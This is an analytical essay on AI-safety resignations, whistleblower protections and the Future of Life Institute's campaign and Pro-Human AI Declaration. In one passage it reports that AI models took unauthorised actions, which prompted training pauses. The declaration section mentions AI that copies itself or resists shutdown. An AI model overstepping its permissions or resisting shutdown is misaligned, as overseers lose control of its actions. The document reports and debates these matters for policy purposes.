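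David Robinson left OpenAI about a month later. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 of its launches, and he argued in an essay for *The Atlantic* that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough". The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) summarises his remedy as the rigour of a nuclear plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reports his main argument, that OpenAI's method of releasing a system, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson's account matters for the state laws that require developers to publish safety documents, because he oversaw such documents and thought that a company could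 produce them for every launch and still not be careful enough.

On 8 October Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with their main aim of making the next model easier to ship. He writes that he once told himself the risks were remote so that he could keep doing work he loved. He rejects the argument that a responsible company or country must win the race, because he thinks none is prepared to safely build the AI they are racing to build. He says LawZero lacks time and "people like you", so he is offering people who leave a place to go, but he is also recruiting for LawZero.

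Bengio allows that there are "real reasons to continue", mainly that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Employees can also issue warnings without resigning. After Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Some people who care about safety have joined AI companies. Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he was leaving a grant-maker to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. Two former OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 letter also now work at Anthropic.

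The strength of the case for leaving or staying depends partly on the job. A researcher who makes models more capable, as Coxon did, slows the company a little by leaving. When a safety researcher leaves, the company may lose somebody who would have noticed a dangerous fault, and it may ship the model anyway. Bengio addresses the employees who care most about safety, so if only they take his advice, the companies will keep the people who care least. He would reply that safety staff are helping to ship the models without making the world safer. Both sides can cite events from summer 2026. In July more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies called for tools to slow automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic then took steps to pause training, partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions. Yet OpenAI began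 training a much more powerful model on 28 August.

Safety staff can also leave a company and help oversee it from outside. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes moving to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. Benton thinks competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety. An outside evaluator isn't under that pressure, but depends on the companies for access.

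By Aguirre's reasoning, resignations from one company could not stop the race, because its competitors would continue until governments restrained them all. Bengio doubts that sufficient regulation will come in time and puts more hope in building a safer kind of AI. Resignations would help Aguirre's plan mostly through publicity, and Coxon's drew a good deal. The essay's argument against inevitability also applies to AI-company employees more than to any other readers. Coxon described colleagues who had accepted that the race was happening and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. Aguirre asks readers to give up that acceptance, and these employees could act on his argument immediately.

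### Protection for those who speak

From about 2017, OpenAI employees who wanted to stay free to speak out after leaving risked losing shares they had already earned, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by AIWI, an organisation that helps AI-company whistleblowers find legal support. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or even mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign when he left in 2024, risking shares worth an estimated $1.7 million to $2 million, about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported on the agreements that May, OpenAI said it would not cancel anyone's vested shares and dropped the clause from its standard exit agreement. Anthropic removed similar terms from its own agreements.

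The signatories of the 2024 letter asked companies to create anonymous channels for reporting risks, support open criticism and not punish employees who share confidential information about risks. California wrote part of this into law in SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025. The law bars frontier developers from retaliating against an employee who reports a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with power to act. It covers only staff whose work includes assessing or managing critical safety risks, and it does not cover warnings made directly to the public. It probably would not have protected Coxon, who worked on training and posted his warning on social media.

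The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before Congress, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would make secrecy agreements unenforceable against people who report risks in good faith, let them sue in federal court instead of going to private arbitration, and entitle them to double back pay.

FLI comes closest to taking a position on AI-company staff in its AI Safety Index, which grades companies on whether they let employees raise safety concerns. AIWI notes that in the January 2026 edition, only Anthropic scored 10 out of 10 for stating that its secrecy and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. OpenAI and Google each scored 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero. Employees can use these grades to judge how safe it is to speak up at a given company, but not to decide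 whether to keep working there.

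## How the Future of Life Institute turned the essay into outreach

On the home page of *Keep the Future Human*, FLI invites readers to sign up for updates and "learn how you can get involved in preserving a human future". The rest of the page mostly offers more reading, including *Control Inversion*, Aguirre's later essay on superintelligent agents. FLI keeps its practical suggestions on its own website.

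### The action page

The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s action page, *Protect what's human*, begins with two easy requests. Visitors can sign up for action alerts, invitations to act "at the moment when it matters most". They can also tell friends and family that companies are building AI to replace people, using a ready-made social media pack. Further down, FLI suggests showing people what AI can already do, for example with a demonstration that produces fake, personalised tweets discouraging people from voting. Visitors can also question AI companies about their results in the AI Safety Index, sign open letters or donate. People who make videos and other media about AI risk can apply for funding from FLI's Digital Media Accelerator.

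The alerts are probably the most useful item, because legislators notice messages most in the week of a vote. FLI's example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill for which thousands of people signed letters or posted their stories. FLI doesn't mention that the governor vetoed it. The open letters are dated. The most popular of the three on display, with 31,810 signatures on its counter, is the 2023 letter calling for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, which the leading companies surpassed long ago. Another is the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose supporters include Sam Altman and Elon Musk.

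FLI addresses visitors as relatives, friends, customers, media makers and donors. It warns them that companies are building AI "for your employer", but suggests nothing they could do at work or through a union. It also offers no advice to AI-company staff, and none on voting or writing to a representative unless an alert includes it. US law bars FLI, as a charity, from campaigning for candidates but lets it lobby for laws within limits, so FLI could tell people whom to write to.

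FLI also presents the essay on the action page under the heading "Our plan to keep humans in control", although Aguirre says the essay is not FLI's official position. FLI's largest campaigns have asked for things other than caps on computation, but a visitor to the page would reasonably conclude that FLI is campaigning for those caps.

### The contest

On 3 September 2025 FLI launched a contest for digital work based on the essay. Keep The Future Human's *Creative Contest* lists five grand prizes of $10,000, ten runner-up prizes of $5,000 and up to five special prizes of $2,500, for a total of up to $112,500. Entries could be in any form that took no more than 20 minutes to experience. FLI's suggestions included a video essay, a comic-book version, a story set in 2050 and a game about managing a society that is developing superintelligence.

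Aguirre and his colleagues planned to judge entries on how well they engaged with the essay and served the contest's goals, how well they were made, and how easily a wide range of people could enjoy them. The goals included spreading the essay's ideas and motivating "action in the real world". Entrants who added a plan for reaching a specific audience could be considered for another $500 to carry it out. FLI also offered people a $30 voucher for each new entrant they recruited.

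One suggested entry was a "Keep the Future Human" plank for a political party's platform, or the platform of a new party. A good one would have supplied a version of the essay's programme that a candidate could defend to voters, which the essay lacks. The rules were less well suited to campaigning. Entrants could not publish their work until the 48 hours before the results, which FLI scheduled for mid-December 2025. A video finished in September would therefore have had no audience for three months.

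The contest page lists no winners and gives no figures for entries or viewers. FLI did publish results for an earlier contest. According to its *Superintelligence Imagined*, nine judges chose six winners from more than 180 entries in 2024 and divided $70,000 among them.

### The New Orleans meeting

FLI had more visible success building coalitions. Its October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence gathered over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety. From 26 to 28 January 2026, FLI brought potential allies to New Orleans for a meeting called "Keep The Future Human".

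About 90 people came to the meeting, and they did not know who else FLI had invited until they entered the room, according to a Verge report reposted by the Institute for Family Studies, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The event page, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), lists about 100 names, including FLI staff and the event organisers. The list includes people from the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (part of the largest US union federation), Progressive Democrats of America and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. It also includes Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's show *War Room* and Megan Garcia, who sued a chatbot company after the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

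FLI left out the big AI companies. AI Chief's *AI's Political Resistance Rises* (2026), which retells The Verge's report, quotes FLI's Emilia Javorsky calling this "a very deliberate design choice". She said corporations tend to dominate such conferences because of their size and money. At FLI's 2017 Asilomar conference, by contrast, leading figures from the technology industry helped draft the principles. Aguirre told The Verge that some of those former colleagues now run companies racing to build AGI. The list still includes Connor Leahy, chief executive of the AI start-up Conjecture and a prominent critic of the race.

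Aguirre opened the meeting with the essay's argument. According to Marianna Richardson of the G20 Interfaith Forum, which later endorsed the declaration, he described a "race to replace" human work and relationships, and asked participants to produce a statement of principles by the end. They discussed wealth and power, human dignity, and then freedom and privacy. Some argued that AI is not inevitable and that unions and community organisations should counterbalance the companies.

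Every position in the declaration had the support of at least 94% of those present, according to The Verge. That is impressive agreement for a group that included allies of both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, though FLI had chosen the guests and left out the people most likely to object.

### What the declaration keeps and what it drops

FLI published the Pro-Human AI Declaration on 4 March 2026. According to FLI's press release, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the declaration has 33 principles under five headings. Several come from the essay, usually in a looser form.

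| Subject | The essay | The declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Forbidden until an international agreement lifts the cap on computation | Forbidden until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it |
| AGI | Licensed only if the developer can guarantee that the risk is bounded | Review before development, and independent oversight, for highly autonomous systems that may be hard to control |
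| Computation | Official register and numerical caps | Nothing |
| Off-switch | AGI needs a kill switch that nobody can remove | Operators must be able to shut down any powerful AI promptly |
| Liability | Strict, joint and several for AGI; executives personally liable for gross negligence | Liability for defects, false claims about capability and poor safety controls; criminal penalties for some executives |
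| International control | An agency modelled on the nuclear inspectorate | Nothing |
| Personal data | Royalties for people whose data trains AI | Rights to see, correct and delete data |
| Children and family | No separate measures | No exploiting children's emotional attachment; no replacing family, friends or faith communities |
| Legal personhood for AI | No measure | Forbidden |

The declaration keeps the ban on superintelligence and its conditions, but it does not define superintelligence or name anyone to judge whether scientists agree. A company could endorse the ban and keep training larger models while denying that any of them is superintelligent. Under the essay's cap, an inspector could check compliance by counting operations. But improvements in algorithms had begun to make Aguirre's figure of 10²⁷ FLOP obsolete, a problem that a ban stated as a principle avoids.

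The declaration says that nobody should design AI that can improve itself autonomously, copy itself or resist being shut down, however little computation the system uses. It is stricter than the essay's licensing scheme on this point. The principle could affect AI companies sooner than the ban on superintelligence, because they now use their models for a growing share of their own research.

The first endorsers included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Bannon, the former US national security adviser Susan Rice and the broadcaster Glenn Beck. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) now has the support of 908 individual signatories and 313 organisations. One signatory is Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and went on to run Microsoft's consumer AI business. His signature suggests either that the principles have gained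 support within the industry or that an AI executive risks very little by signing them.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute supports the "spirit" of the principles and attached its own statement, asking for stronger collective bargaining, a voice for workers in AI research and protection for copyright. These demands give workers more to organise around than either the essay or the action page does. The institute also disagrees with Aguirre about the technology. It writes that AI "does not supersede the knowledge, experience, and hands-on work" that many jobs require, whereas he warns workers that AGI will supersede them. The institute and Aguirre can still campaign together for limits, but a union that doubts AI can replace its members has less reason to insist on a ban.

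### Advertisements, a petition and an assembly

FLI began advertising a month before it released the declaration. In *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026), it announced that the Protect What's Human campaign could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. North Carolina's share was $1.2 million for television, streaming and online advertisements, according to Cardinal & Pine (2026), a local news site. The two advertisements show children reading and riding bikes, farmers in wheat fields and carpenters at work. The narration contrasts tools, which made people stronger, with machines that replace them.

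Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that the advertisements were a call to action and that the public had "to demand change from the government". As a "bare minimum", he wanted outside safety tests before companies release AI systems, like the trials a new drug must pass. Such tests are a much smaller request than closing the Gates, and a state legislator could put them into a bill much more easily.

Ekō, a campaigning group that claims 23 million members, turned the declaration into a public petition. In *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), Ekō promises to deliver the petition to policymakers and company executives to give "brave lawmakers a political mandate". The target is one million signatures, equal to about 4% of Ekō's claimed membership. In November 2026, *Pro Human Declaration*, one of its sign-up pages, still listed the one-million target and showed no running total.

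The short text on Ekō's *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026) contains only the declaration's five headings, such as "Keep Humans in Charge", and a link to the full version. None of the headings mentions superintelligence, so even a million signatures would be weak evidence that a million people want to ban it. Ekō also directs its appeal against "billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman", which may suit its own members better than the conservatives FLI worked hard to recruit.

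On 15 September FLI held a one-day Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The day before, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, was due to appear with Sanders and Bannon. Combs (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and former Trump adviser to join AI event in Washington*, also expected labour leaders and politicians from both parties. More than 650 people attended, according to FLI's *Communications*.

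Some of the people FLI brought together have since formed more permanent organisations. Aguirre co-founded the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and plans to coordinate policy work, including with countries other than the United States and China. The coalition's executive director, Lara Galinsky, was on the New Orleans list.

### Whether a broader message helps

Because extinction ranks low among the public's worries about AI, a campaign about superintelligence alone would start with a small audience. Parents, teachers and churches already have other reasons to oppose AI companies. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, told The Verge that her union has limited power over lawmakers on its own, but that a coalition of unions, religious groups and allies from both parties could have much more. Ben Cumming, FLI's head of communications,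 told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was "the only issue" on which Bannon, Ralph Nader, Beck and Sanders were fighting for the same thing.

The wider agenda also fits Aguirre's argument. He objects to AI that replaces people, and a chatbot that takes the place of a teenager's friends does so on a small scale. Chatbot rules could also prepare for stricter ones, because a regulator that can delay a chatbot until it passes a safety test will have staff, powers and precedents it could later use on more dangerous systems.

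The main risk is that lawmakers will grant the easy requests and stop there. A legislature can require labels on AI-generated images, restrict companion apps for children and deny AI legal personhood without slowing the race to AGI. Humans in Control, a grassroots group whose founder, Vael Gates, was on the New Orleans list, describes a related risk in its plans, that people may care about present harms without wanting to organise around the loss of control. The group tries to connect the two in its training, and it openly states that its final aim is a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

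The declaration has no such aim and contains nothing about other countries, which leaves it open to a familiar criticism. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House say FLI's "doomerism" will slow innovation and let China get ahead. Aguirre answers in the essay that rival governments should verify each other's restraint, but a signatory who relies on the declaration alone has no answer.

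Broadening therefore makes sense as a way to recruit people, as long as FLI then asks more of them. FLI has kept making the harder demands in its own name. In September, for instance, its policy director called for pressure on AI companies to limit their use of AI that improves itself. But the advertisements and the petition, meant to reach the most people, mention AGI least.

### Reach and results

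Most of the available figures measure activity. *Stand with humanity*, another version of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) action page, reports that "over 1000 people" had signed up for action alerts, a small fraction of the number who signed the pause letter. FLI's newsletter list grew from more than 40,000 to more than 70,000, though people subscribe for many reasons. The $8 million for advertising was a maximum, and FLI's announcement does not show how much it eventually spent.

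The February poll cannot show whether the advertisements worked, because FLI ran it only once, nationally, ten days after the campaign began. A fair test would have been to survey the five states before and after the advertisements and compare them with similar states. The five did not include California, New York or Illinois, the three states with frontier AI laws.

The clearest sign of influence on a government is in Florida. In March 2026 Governor Ron DeSantis directed state agencies to work with FLI on training for crisis counsellors and on a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. These measures might help families, and they show that a Republican governor was willing to work with FLI, but they do not restrict AGI.

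FLI has heard encouraging words at the federal level. When Fox Business asked President Trump in April whether AI needed a kill switch, he said "there should be" one. But as the Assembly approached in September, *Bernie Sanders to Join Forces With Steve Bannon and Anthropic Researcher* (Wright, 2026) described Trump brushing off the threat from AI while golfing in Ireland.

After the midterm elections, Kleinman (2026), FLI's head of US policy, declared in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning" and that voters in both Republican and Democratic states had embraced candidates who promised to regulate AI. He named no candidate or race and cited no survey of why people voted as they did. Even if he is right about the voters, September's surge of attention to AI risk could explain their choices without FLI's campaign. The winners have not had time to pass anything, so their votes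 on bills in 2027 will be better evidence than their campaign promises.
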